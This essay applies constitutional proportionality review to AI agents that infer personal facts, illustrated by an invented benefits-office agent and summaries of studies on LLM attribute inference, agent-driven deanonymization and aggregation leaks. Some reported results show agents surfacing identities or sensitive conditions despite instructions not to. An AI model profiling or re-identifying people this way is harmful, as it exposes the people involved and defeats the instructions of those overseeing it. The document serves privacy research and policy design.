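# Proportionality review as a template for limiting what AI agents may infer from personal data

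## What proportionality review is and why inference tests it

Proportionality review is the method many courts use to decide whether a government may limit a right. Few rights are absolute. Police may enter a home with a warrant, and a tax office may demand to know what a person earns, although both acts intrude on privacy. To tell such acts from abuses, German and Canadian courts and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ask much the same questions, though they arrange them differently.

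Proportionality review has recently become relevant to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that pursue a task over several steps using tools and data sources. An agent can combine scattered records about a person and infer something that appears in none of them, so somebody has to decide which inferences it may make. Courts have long experience with a similar problem, how far the state may go in collecting and using citizens' data, and the questions they ask are an obvious place to start.

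### The four steps

Suppose a public library keeps losing books, and its manager wants guards to search every visitor's bag at the exit. If a visitor objected, a court using proportionality review would assess the plan in four steps.

The court would begin with the legitimate aim. The limit must serve a purpose that may justify limiting the right, such as protecting the collection, and not just satisfy the manager's curiosity about what people carry. Next comes suitability, which requires that the measure be able to further the aim. Bag searches can turn up stolen books, so the plan passes, though it would fail if the books were vanishing from the delivery van. The third step is necessity, which requires that no less intrusive measure would do the job. The plan may well fail here, because magnetic tags and a gate at the door might catch the same thefts without anyone looking into a bag. If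 the tags turn out not to work, the court reaches balancing, where the gain must be worth the intrusion. A library that searches a hundred thousand bags a year, with the letters and medicines inside, to save twenty paperbacks could well lose on balancing even if no less intrusive measure would have stopped the thefts.

The Department of Justice Canada notes in *Section 1*, its commentary on the limitation clause of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, that the first three steps all start from the purpose of the law. Judges do not take full account of how badly the measure hurts the people it affects until the final weighing.

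Before any of this, the visitor has to show that the search limits a right. Lawyers call an act that does so an interference. The burden then moves to the library. The rule is plainest in Canadian law, where whoever defends the limit, usually the government, must prove on a balance of probabilities that it is justified, meaning that the justification is more likely than not to hold. Courts expect cogent evidence, but reason and logic may be enough where social science evidence is inconclusive or nobody could produce any.

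This burden matters most when the facts are uncertain. Governments often legislate without knowing whether a measure will work, and a court that insisted on definitive proof at every step would strike down much reasonable policy. In *So What is the Real Legacy of Oakes?* (2006), the constitutional scholar Sujit Choudhry treats this as the main problem the Canadian test left behind. He argues that the Supreme Court of Canada has to decide who bears the risk of factual uncertainty, and that it has done so inconsistently. An office that deploys an AI agent without measuring how often the agent's conclusions are wrong would face the same problem more acutely, since it could have found out.

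### Germany: all four steps, applied to data

German constitutional law applies the full test directly to personal data. The leading case is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), which lawyers call the Census judgment. Parliament had passed a law ordering a complete population count, with questions about work, housing and workplaces and a fine for anyone who refused to answer. Citizens filed constitutional complaints against the law.

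The Court derived a right of informational self-determination from the general right of personality, which rests on human dignity and the free development of the person. The right lets individuals decide, in principle, whether their personal data is disclosed and how it is used. The Court saw a need for this right because computers let authorities keep data indefinitely, retrieve it within seconds and combine it with data from other sources into partial or nearly complete profiles, while the person concerned had little control over whether the profile was accurate. The Court also worried that people who cannot tell what others know about them may start to avoid anything that attracts attention. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a demonstration may stay at home.

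Parliament may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but the restriction must be proportionate and set out in a statute clear enough for citizens to understand. Parliament must also provide organisational and procedural safeguards, including notification, deletion and independent data protection officers.

The Court held that the sensitivity of data depends on why an authority wants it and what the authority could infer by linking it to other data, not on its content alone. Under automatic processing, the Court concluded, "it can therefore no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant." For example, a utility uses a water meter reading to calculate a bill, but an official could use the same reading as evidence of how many people live in a flat.

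The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the census under this test. It found that gathering information for planning public policy was a legitimate aim and that a full count could supply that information. It also found the count necessary, because voluntary sample surveys still had too many sources of error and using existing administrative registers would be no less intrusive. Officials would first have to create a way to link records about the same person. The Court found that the burden on citizens was not unreasonable. However, it based its approval on what was known at the time and told the legislature to reconsider the census as statistical methods improved.

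But the Court struck down two powers to share the data. Under the first, municipalities were to compare census answers with the civil registers and correct the registers accordingly. Under the second, statistical offices could pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. The Act forbade officials to use what they learned from the comparison against the individual, but the judges thought this insufficient because registration offices passed their data on in turn, so nobody could foresee which authority would use it or for what purpose. The ruling rests on the principle of purpose limitation, which requires an authority that holds data for one purpose to have a separate justification for using it for another.

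The census passed review largely because its end product was anonymous statistics, so the judgment is not a general licence for large-scale data processing in a good cause. The Court added that it would have judged differently if officials had been able to link the answers to the files of other authorities. An agent that looks up a named person in several registers is in that situation from the start.

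### Canada: two tests, and the less famous one decides

Section 1 of the Canadian Charter allows limits on rights if they are reasonable and "demonstrably justified". Judges apply it through the Oakes test, named after *R v Oakes*, a 1986 drug case. The test's four parts match the four steps of proportionality review under different names. Courts in countries including Fiji, Israel and South Africa have cited it.

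The strictness of the test has changed over time. Choudhry recounts how the Supreme Court relaxed it within ten months of *Oakes*, in *Edwards Books*, a case about Sunday closing. *Oakes* had required the means that impaired the right as little as possible. In *Edwards Books* the judges asked only whether the law impaired it "as little as is reasonably possible", and gave the legislature room to choose among imperfect schemes. Anyone copying the proportionality test into a set of rules therefore has to choose which version to use.

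The Oakes test seldom decides privacy cases. Section 8 of the Charter protects everyone against "unreasonable search or seizure". *Canada's Legal Framework for Lawful Access*, a report by the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), identifies this right as particularly salient to state access to communications. Under section 8, judges first ask whether the state interfered with a reasonable expectation of privacy, since only then was there a search or seizure. If it did, they ask whether the search or seizure was reasonable. A search is reasonable if the law authorises it, the law itself is reasonable and officials carry out the search reasonably.

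The word "reasonable" in section 8 already covers much of what a court would examine under section 1, so the Oakes test is unlikely to save a search that fails under section 8, as the Department of Justice Canada explains in *Section 8*. Courts still apply the ideas behind the test's four steps under section 8, but in no fixed order. They weigh the importance of the state's objective against the effect on privacy. They generally expect a law to use the least intrusive means, and they reject methods that sweep in an inordinate number of innocent people.

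The burden of proof also works differently. Claimants normally have to establish the expectation of privacy. If officials searched without a warrant, courts presume the search was unreasonable, and the state has to show otherwise. Courts relax some of these demands for administrative inspections, which are meant to check compliance with a scheme rather than to prosecute. A benefits office would probably argue that its checks are inspections of this kind.

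Since 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada has used a separate test for officials' discretionary decisions. It asks whether the official struck a proportionate balance between the Charter right and the aims of the statute, and more than one balance can be reasonable. A court could therefore apply one test to the law that permits a benefits office's data searches and another to the office's decision about a particular recipient.

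### Strasbourg: three tests and a margin

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, home and correspondence. An applicant must first bring the complaint within one of those four interests. The Court then applies three tests, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) sets out in order. (The Court's Registry writes these guides, and they do not bind the judges.)

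The interference must be in accordance with the law: the domestic rules must be accessible and foreseeable in their effect, and must include safeguards against arbitrary use. If they fall short, the state loses and the Court need not go further. The interference must also pursue an aim listed in Article 8, which are national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of the rights and freedoms of others. The government has to demonstrate the aim, but the Court usually accepts the one it offers after brief discussion.

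Most of the argument takes place under the third test, whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". This test covers the whole weighing, though its wording makes it easy to confuse with the necessity step. The state must show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the measure proportionate to the aim. In data cases, according to the European Court of Human Rights' data protection guide (2025), the judges also check whether the authority limited the amount of data, kept it accurate, stored it no longer than needed, used it for the original purpose and was open about the processing.

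The names line up roughly as follows.

| Step | Germany | Canada, section 1 | Strasbourg, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Overriding public interest | Pressing and substantial objective | An aim on the Article 8 list |
| Suitability | Suitability | Rational connection | Part of "necessary in a democratic society" |
| Necessity | Necessity | Minimal impairment | Part of "necessary in a democratic society" |
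| Balancing | Proportionality in the strict sense | Final balancing | Part of "necessary in a democratic society" |

Because the Strasbourg court is an international court reviewing states, it also allows them a margin of appreciation, which is some latitude in judging what their own society requires. A national court has less need of this. The width of the margin varies with the issue and with what is at stake for the individual. In *Khelili v. Switzerland* (2011), police had kept the word "prostitute" in a woman's file for years based on a vague allegation. The margin was narrow, and Switzerland lost.

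It was wide in *Le Marrec v. France* (2024), which is about as close as the case law comes to a benefits office looking for false claims. A French welfare authority had processed a claimant's IP address and other connection data, which placed him in another country. The Court accepted that the authority was protecting France's economic well-being and preventing crime. The authority had published the rules on its website, so they were accessible. The data was not sensitive and gave only a very approximate picture of the man.

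Welfare agencies should be cautious about relying on this. The authority in *Le Marrec* learned roughly where somebody was, which is very different from learning whom that person lives with. The margin of appreciation is also a reason for an international court to defer to national authorities, and it does not justify leniency when an agency decides what its own software may do.

### From collecting data to drawing conclusions

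In an invented example, a city's benefits office supports 50,000 recipients. Those who live with a partner must declare it, because the partner's income affects the payment. 1,000 recipients have a partner they have not declared, but the office does not know who they are. It asks an AI agent to find them and gives it access to five sources: the benefit files, the population register, household water use, parking permits and public social media posts. The agent decides which source to open next and what to compare.

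In one hypothetical case, a recipient's file shows that she lives alone, but her water use has doubled since March. A man with a registered address across town holds a parking permit for her street, and a public photograph shows the two of them on holiday. The agent reports that she probably has an undeclared partner.

The agent has combined data about the woman from separate sources, which is aggregation. It has also drawn an inference, a conclusion about her that is not stated in the data. The city may have held the water readings, the permit and the register entry lawfully, and she may have known about all of them, but the conclusion is new and concerns her intimate life. It may also be wrong, since the man could be her brother and a leaking cistern could explain the water readings.

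Rules about collection don't handle this kind of inference well. They apply when someone collects data, such as when an official demands a document or installs a device. In the example, software may simply have read records the office already had. A rule that the office may hold only necessary data would help a little, but the office has an ordinary reason to keep each record.

Courts have considered the problem. To decide whether there was a search, Canadian judges look at what the state's activity may "tend to reveal", including in combination with other available information. *Gomboc* (2010) concerned a device that recorded the flow of electricity into a house. The pattern supported a strong inference that someone was growing marijuana inside, and the Department of Justice Canada reads the case as recognising a reasonable expectation of privacy in such data. An earlier case had found no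 such expectation in less detailed electricity records. The German court returned to the subject in 2023 with a judgment on automated data analysis by the police.

In *Drelon v. France* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against an inference drawn by people. A man who wanted to give blood declined to answer questions about his sex life. The blood service had collected almost nothing from him, but it recorded in his file a guess about his sexual practices based only on his refusal. The Court held that personal data must have a precise and accurate factual basis and cannot rest on speculation.

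### Setting limits before the fact

These cases also show the main difficulty in applying proportionality review to AI agents. A court reviews an existing law or a completed act, with a record, arguments from two sides and months to think. An agent needs limits before it starts, when nobody knows which records will seem relevant, and again each time it considers opening another source. If a judge later finds that the benefits office went too far, the judge may order it to delete the report on the woman and restore her payments, but no order can make the caseworker forget the report.

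Legal review can also take place before an intrusion. The German judges ruled on the census before officials had sent out any demands for information, making an exception to their usual practice because enforcement would have reached every citizen within a very short time. Canadian law goes further, since section 8 is expressly meant to prevent unjustified searches before they happen and by default requires prior authorisation by a neutral decision-maker.

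Proportionality review can also be applied to measures that do not yet exist. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, has published a checklist for people drafting legislation. Under EDPS (2019), drafters first check that the law is accessible and foreseeable, and stop if it is not. They then test necessity and, separately, proportionality. To test proportionality, they assess how important the aim is and how well the measure would serve it, then how serious the interference would be, and then whether the aim and the interference are in fair balance. If not, they look for safeguards that could restore the balance.

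This is useful evidence that the steps can work in advance, but drafters of legislation have an easier task than an agent's operator. They assess one measure whose contents they can read, while the benefits office would be assessing a process that may take a different course for each of 50,000 people. The EDPS also declines to say what a proportionate measure looks like in general, leaving the legislator to judge case by case.

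The Strasbourg judgments of 2021 on bulk interception, the practice of collecting communications in quantity and filtering them afterwards, come closer to a running check. The Court required "end-to-end safeguards": an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, national authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and the operation must be subject to supervision and an independent review afterwards. An agent would need roughly these safeguards, but it decides its stages as it works, so they are not known in advance as those of an interception programme are.

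How much the benefits office can decide in advance depends partly on what is at stake. The European Court of Human Rights lets states apply general rules to situations defined in advance, even if some individual cases come out harshly. It has refused to accept this where a person could lose their only home, because the balancing then normally has to consider the individual. By analogy, the office could make a general rule that its agent may not open social media posts. It is harder to write a rule for whether a jump in one woman's water use justifies looking up who parks in her street, and the agent will have to answer that question long before any court does.

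## Finding out what an agent can infer

Proportionality review needs something specific to assess. A court reviewing the library's bag searches knows what the guards will do, but the benefits office cannot judge whether an inference is necessary, or how intrusive it is, until it knows that its agent can make that inference. The office therefore has to start with an inventory of the conclusions the agent could reach about recipients from the sources it can open, with a measure of how often each would be right.

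Marking the sensitive data fields is quick, but it can miss much of what an agent can infer. In the invented example, it would identify some health details in the benefit files and little else, because a water reading is just a number of cubic metres and a parking permit is just a number plate and a street. The legal objection to this method comes from the Census judgment, in which the German court held that sensitivity depends on what an authority can learn by linking data. The practical objection is that people are bad at recognising what can be inferred from data.

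In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 adults in the United States short texts in the style of online comments. Each text revealed one of eight attributes, such as age, income or relationship status, and participants rated how likely a language model was to infer each attribute. They did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, which worked in 28% of cases. An experienced data protection officer might do better but would face a harder task, because the officer would have to foresee what five sources reveal together, whereas the participants read one short text at a time.

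### Guessing attributes from text

Much of the later research builds on *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). In its best-known example, someone complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, worked out by hand what they could about eight attributes of each writer, and asked nine language models to do the same. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It reached 98% on sex and about 92% on relationship status, but only 63% on income. After commercial anonymisation software removed place names, dates and even words such as "husband", GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

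The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own judgement of each profile, which the writers never confirmed. The researchers scored only what a human reader could work out, and were confident enough to use 1,066 of 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The figure therefore doesn't show how many people leave clues that a reader could use. The difference in cost is clearer, as the models needed about a hundredth of the money and far less time than human readers. An office that could once have studied only a few suspects this closely could now study all its recipients.

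In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) later ran Staab's method on a newer model, GPT-4o, and got 89% accuracy on artificial profiles. They also built a system that was slightly less accurate but traced each inference to the posts behind it. Among 208 real Reddit users, this system typically relied on about 3% of a person's posts to infer age or sex. A model that saw only those posts still got the attribute right 52% of the time, against 7.5% with the same number of posts picked at random. An official who judges how sensitive a file is by sampling a few pages will therefore probably miss the pages that make such inferences possible.

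Results also vary widely by attribute. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2's statements about users earned high scores 86% of the time for interests but only 45% for family composition. The second figure is well below the 92% that Staab and colleagues found for relationship status with a much older model. The studies used different data and scoring, so the benefits office could not rely on either figure and would have to test its own agent on its own kind of records.

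### Agents that go looking

In the experiments so far, the researchers gave the model a fixed body of text, but an agent can search for missing information. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 30 consenting computer scientists, giving it only each person's name and main affiliation. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person on the public web, and human checkers confirmed 93% of them. Human experts found 15 facts per person, all correct. The agent's average profile therefore contained six or seven errors, which a reader could not easily identify. The researchers chose academics because they leave an unusually large public trail, so an agent would find less about most people.

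Other experiments concern re-identification, which means linking an anonymous text to a named person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to work out who the users were. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. In a second test, on 33 scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published in redacted form, the agent appeared to identify nine, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than people trying to hide, so the 67% probably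 overstates the risk to a typical anonymous user.

The same researchers measured how the risk grows with the amount of data. They split each Reddit film fan's posts into two profiles and had GPT-5.2 try to match them, at a setting where nine in ten of its matches were correct. It matched 3% of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, on 822 artificial interviews written around public facts about real people, so the right answer was known in every case. The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Without web search, three models still named 15% to 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. Blocking an agent's access to a source therefore does not always keep the information from it, at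 least for people with some public profile.

Wen and Li also found that an agent's final answers don't reliably show what it has learned, so testing only the answers can miss it. When they instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro not to identify anyone, it named no one in its answers, but its searches still brought up the subject's name in 62% of a sample of interviews.

### Harmless answers that add up

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which one agent questions several others, each holding a table that reveals little on its own. In one scenario, the first table matches customer numbers to names, the second lists what each customer bought, and the third covers insurance claims. Together, the agents' answers reveal that a man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one.

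When the agents answering the questions used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, they stopped the questioner from learning the secret in 31% of the sensitive cases on Qwen3-32B, 34% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% on GPT-5. Asking them to consider what the questioner might be piecing together raised these rates to between 89% and 97%, but also made them refuse more legitimate requests. Success in harmless tasks fell from 66% to 53% on Gemini. A better approach was to have the agents share a record of the questions each had received and refuse if any of them objected. They then blocked the questioner in 86% to 90% of the sensitive cases and did no worse on harmless tasks than before. The questioner had a correct plan from the start, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

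The benefits office has a single agent and no attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines this situation using 1,000 artificial cases. In each case, two or more sources together support a sensitive conclusion that no single source is enough to support. For example, a user asks an agent to prepare an expense report for a manager. The agent reads a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete clauses, and tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job.

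In an updated version of the study, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 89% of cases. The researchers had made sure that the conclusion could be inferred in every case. The result therefore shows that newer models seldom withhold a sensitive conclusion when they can infer it, but it doesn't measure how often such disclosures happen in practice.

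There is also a mathematical reason not to test sources one by one. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain of agents, each holding some private information *S* and producing an output *O*. The mutual information *I(O; S)* measures how much an observer learns about *S* from seeing *O*. A designer can cap this quantity for each agent, but the chain as a whole may reveal significantly more even if every agent stays under its cap.

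*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the problem to an old one in database security. Even if a personnel database answers only questions about totals, anyone can learn the manager's salary by asking for the department's total pay with and without the manager. Each answer is harmless on its own, so requiring permission for each question separately would not prevent this. Similarly, approving the agent's access to the water records and then to the parking permits does not settle whether it may use them together.

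### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure that the benefits office could follow before its agent sees a live case.

The office would first list the attributes that matter. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful rule for choosing them. It uses attributes that people commonly regard as private and that influence everyday behaviour, such as diet or spending, because those attributes leave traces in ordinary records. Its list includes diabetes, pregnancy, religion and financial distress. The office would add the undeclared partner, because it needs to know both how well the agent does its job and what else the agent learns.

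Next, the office needs people whose attributes it already knows. It could recruit a few hundred recipients who agree to the test and describe their own circumstances. Few people with an undeclared partner would volunteer, but the office could include couples who have declared and remove the declaration from the files the agent sees. These couples may be easier to detect than people who are hiding a partner, so the test would probably overstate how well the agent finds undeclared partners. The office could instead use past fraud cases, but these include only the partners it already knew how to find. Artificial records would protect everyone's privacy, but they would contain only the patterns their designers thought of.

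The office then compares the agent's accuracy with the base rate, which is how common the attribute is. In the invented example, 1,000 of 50,000 recipients (2%) have an undeclared partner, so an agent that cleared everyone without opening a file would be right 98% of the time. The office should therefore record separately what share of the real cases the agent finds and what share of the other recipients it wrongly reports. If half of the volunteers live with a partner, the agent's reports will look much more reliable in the test than they would among all recipients.

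For attributes such as pregnancy, a control run helps remove lucky guesses from the results. Huang and colleagues gave AI assistants routine tasks, such as booking a hotel, and access to a user's personal records, then had a second model read the assistant's message and guess the user's condition. They repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the second result from the first. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the condition in its messages, but the second model still listed it in its top three guesses 25 percentage points more often than in the control run.

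Finally, the office repeats the test as it adds sources, starting with none to see what the agent can guess without them. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) follows a similar routine for an assistant that remembers past conversations. After every five sessions, a model answers the same 24 questions about the user. It can't see its earlier answers, and it may reply "undetermined". Both rules are worth copying, because an agent that has to answer will guess, and one that sees its last guess may repeat it.

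The order in which the office adds sources also matters. Water use may reveal little by itself but a good deal once the agent has seen who parks in the street. If the office adds sources in one fixed order, it could therefore attribute to the last source what the combination reveals. The office could test all 31 combinations of five sources, but twenty sources have more than a million, so it would have to choose which to test.

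Each entry in the finished inventory would list the attribute, the smallest set of sources that reveals it, the two error figures, and the model and date of the test. A hypothetical entry might record that the agent identified six in ten pregnancies from the benefit files and social media posts together, and wrongly reported that one in twenty other women were pregnant.

### What the tests miss

A test of this kind measures only the attributes on the list. The office can look for others by asking the agent to write down everything it would conclude about a volunteer and letting the volunteer mark what is true. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) takes a related approach, studying how users react to personal information inferred from their own conversations. But volunteers cannot confirm what they do not know about themselves, such as an undiagnosed illness, and the agent may not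 list everything it could infer. An agent's failure to infer something is also weak evidence that it cannot, because different instructions might have succeeded.

The inventory also goes out of date when the model changes. On 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, Wen and Li found that GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42% of the subjects and GPT-5.6 Terra, released fifteen months later, identified 95%. Part of the gap is because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new. Settings also affect the results. Across all 822 interviews, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 39% to 48% when the researchers let it reason for longer. Huang and colleagues tested the most recent models in any of these experiments, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, but AI companies have released newer ones since.

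The benefits office would therefore have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model or its settings. Many suppliers update their models on their own schedule, so the contract should let the office keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

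## Deciding whether an inference interferes with a right and how seriously

The benefits office now knows from the inventory what its agent could conclude about recipients. Proportionality review applies only if drawing those conclusions interferes with someone's rights. The city might argue that it does not, because the agent only reads records the city already holds lawfully. The most developed answer to this argument is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis*, a judgment of 16 February 2023 on police data analysis in the states of Hesse and Hamburg.

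### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 Hesse bought a program called Gotham from the American software company Palantir and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It let police search previously separate databases together. It automatically copied in the contents of three of them, including the case management system, which holds criminal complaints, notes on traffic accidents and the details of witnesses. At the hearing, the Hesse interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access and that the police used the program in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these, the police were averting a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary, meant to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had emerged. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law but had not yet used it.

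The Court held that automated analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose personal data it uses, even if the police obtained the data lawfully. It relied partly on purpose limitation, a principle familiar from the Census judgment. It added that the analysis can be a separate interference because it generates new knowledge. Linking records can produce suspicions that nobody had before, and software can fill gaps in a person's file with assumptions based on relationships and correlations. The result may burden the person more than the original collection did.

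The Court agreed that there is nothing unusual about detectives piecing together information from different sources, as they have always done, but it concluded that purpose limitation alone might no longer protect people well enough when software does the linking. Purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of this work, and the amount they could do limited what they could learn. Police buy analysis software to remove that limit, which the Court accepted as a legitimate aim. The Court struck down the precautionary powers in both states because they did not require an identifiable danger, a condition that belongs to the balancing step.

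The idea of a separate interference comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's earlier decision in *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020). Police and intelligence services shared a database that they had used mainly to find out which authority to ask about a suspect. An amendment then let them mine it for unknown connections between people, groups and objects. The Court found that the interference lay partly in this ability to generate new intelligence. It voided the power to mine the data for prosecutions, although apparently no authority had ever used that power.

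The 2023 judgment suggests that an automated search may need no justification beyond purpose limitation if the law restricts the data and methods so tightly that the authority learns only what it could realistically have found out by hand with more time. A program that compares a recipient's declared address with the population register would probably qualify, since a clerk could do the same in minutes.

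The agent in the invented example is a harder case. A clerk who needed two hours to go through the five sources for one recipient would need about sixty years of full-time work to check all 50,000. Nobody could realistically have done the whole check by hand, and the judges were concerned about what happens when such practical limits disappear. The office should therefore assume that the agent's inferences are a separate interference, even though it could reply that a clerk could still have studied any one recipient, so no individual is worse off.

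### What makes an interference more serious

The Court requires stronger grounds for more serious interferences, so the next step is to assess how serious the interference is. The Court named the type and amount of data as the most important factors, followed by the methods of analysis, and noted that legislatures can control both. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) consider the choice of datasets a particularly good way to control severity and find it hard to understand why legislatures have used it so little.

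Whoever configures an AI agent has similar choices. The table matches ten of the Court's factors to agent settings. The settings are an adaptation, since the Court was writing for legislatures and had police software in mind.

| Factor | The interference is more serious if | Matching agent setting |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | The software draws on many sources, especially other authorities' data or social networks | Which sources the agent can open, and whether staff have to add each one by hand |
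| Uninvolved people | The data covers people who gave no cause for suspicion | Whether the agent can read records about anyone except the person under review |
| Retention | The authority keeps large amounts of data for long periods | How far back the agent can search, and when the system deletes its notes |
| Internet connection | The software is online | Whether the agent can browse the web |
| Automatic steps | The software keeps matching records without human prompting | How many searches the agent can run before a caseworker has to approve the next |
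| Type of search | The search is open and looks for anything unusual | Whether the agent starts from a named person and a known fact |
| Subject of results | The results concern persons and not just places | Whether reports contain names or only districts and totals |
| Machine evaluation | The software assesses people instead of only showing matches | Whether the agent may state conclusions or only list the records that match |
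| Self-learning methods | The software refines or creates its own search profiles | Whether the agent may invent criteria or carry them over from earlier cases |
| Error rate | Errors are common and hard to detect | The error figures from testing, and whether each conclusion links to its evidence |

The Court also considers how many people a measure affects, whether it happens in secret, and what disadvantages people have reason to fear. A benefits recipient would mainly fear losing the payments.

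Much of the problem in Hesse came from data on uninvolved people. The Court counted victims, witnesses and people who had reported a crime as legally uninvolved. The interior ministry had argued that nobody in the case management system was uninvolved in the police sense, because anyone whom officers had documented was by definition involved. By that reasoning, every driver with a permit for the woman's street would be involved in her benefits case. The number of uninvolved people can be very large. The federal data protection officer told the Court that a single radio cell query, which lists the phones that connected to a particular mast, returns around 100,000 pieces of data.

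Open searches are more intrusive because they examine people who have not yet been connected to a suspected wrong. If the agent looks for unusual water use among all 50,000 recipients, it gives the office reasons to suspect people the office had no questions about. A caseworker who asks the agent to check one recipient after a letter comes back undelivered already has a reason to check, though perhaps a weak one.

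The distinction between a match and an evaluation is also useful for agents. "A man registered across town holds a permit for her street" describes a match between two records, while "She probably has an undeclared partner" is an evaluation. Leaving the final decision to a caseworker doesn't remove the evaluation's influence. The legal scholar Botta warns that even a preparatory statement by a machine can anchor the decision-maker's judgement, in *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, an expert opinion for Berlin's parliament on a bill to reform police powers.

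The self-learning factor is harder to apply. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during use, so a supplier could argue that the agent does not learn. But the Court was worried about software that creates its own search profiles and produces assessments that people cannot easily check. An agent that decides for itself that doubled water use is suspicious, and then looks for parked cars, does something very similar within a single case. It should probably count as self-learning here, whatever the technical definition.

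### Permissions count, not habits

The Court judged the laws by what they permitted, and found that they would let police create "comprehensive profiles of persons, groups and circles with a single click". Both states had assured the Court that the police did not use their powers fully and that existing technology would not have let them. Hamburg's legislature had also replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to make clear that it did not want software to evaluate content autonomously, but the Court saw no significant difference between the two words.

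The benefits office would likewise grade the agent by what it can open and do, not by what it usually does or is instructed to avoid. Wen and Li's experiment supports this, since an agent instructed not to identify anyone still came across people's names in its searches.

A capable agent with unrestricted access could infer almost anything from almost any data, so every use of such an agent would receive the highest grade. The grades are still useful for agents with restricted access, because the Court gave credit for restrictions that the law sets out clearly and that technical safeguards enforce. An agent whose login does not work on the parking database therefore deserves a lower grade than one that has only been told to stay out of it.

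### Canada: what the data tends to reveal

Under section 8 of the Canadian Charter, whether there was a search depends largely on what the information tends to reveal, so this matters before any question of severity. Three Supreme Court cases show how the answer has changed as the judges paid more attention to inference.

In *R v Tessling* (2004), police flew over a house with an infrared camera to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in the image, because it showed that parts of the building were warm but not why, and so revealed almost nothing about life inside. The judges assessed the camera as it then existed and left the question of more capable cameras to a later case.

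In *R v Spencer* (2014), police knew the IP address of a computer used to share child sexual abuse images and asked the internet provider, without a warrant, for the subscriber's name and address. The Court assessed the request by what those details would reveal, which was the link between an identifiable person and specific online activity. It held that the request was a search but allowed the prosecution to use the evidence.

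In *R v Bykovets* (2024), police investigating fraudulent online purchases obtained IP addresses, but no names, from a payment processor. Five of the nine judges held that this was also a search, because an IP address can be the first step towards identifying a person and learning much of what they do online. The four dissenting judges thought the addresses alone revealed little except which internet provider to ask. The police would still need a court's authorisation to get the name, as *Spencer* required.

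The dissenters' argument is reasonable when a judge reviews the first clue before anyone looks for the next. An agent can go from a water reading to a parking permit in seconds, with no such review unless someone builds it in, so the majority's approach suits agents better.

*Tessling* is harder to transfer because it focuses on existing technology, so the office would have to reconsider its answer with every new model. The German approach starts from what the rules allow and needs revising less often. All three Canadian cases also concern police who obtained information from outside. They help describe what a record reveals, but they do not establish that an authority conducts a search whenever it analyses its own files.

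### Strasbourg and Luxembourg: DNA, tax records and partners' names

The European Court of Human Rights comes closer to the German position. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people without convictions. The government argued that a DNA profile was just a sequence of numbers used to identify someone, but the Court pointed out that police could also use it to look for relatives and infer ethnic origin. The ability to find relatives was enough to make keeping the profiles an interference, however rarely police used it. For the cell samples, the Court also took into account that future technology might reveal more from them, which is the opposite of the approach in *Tessling*.

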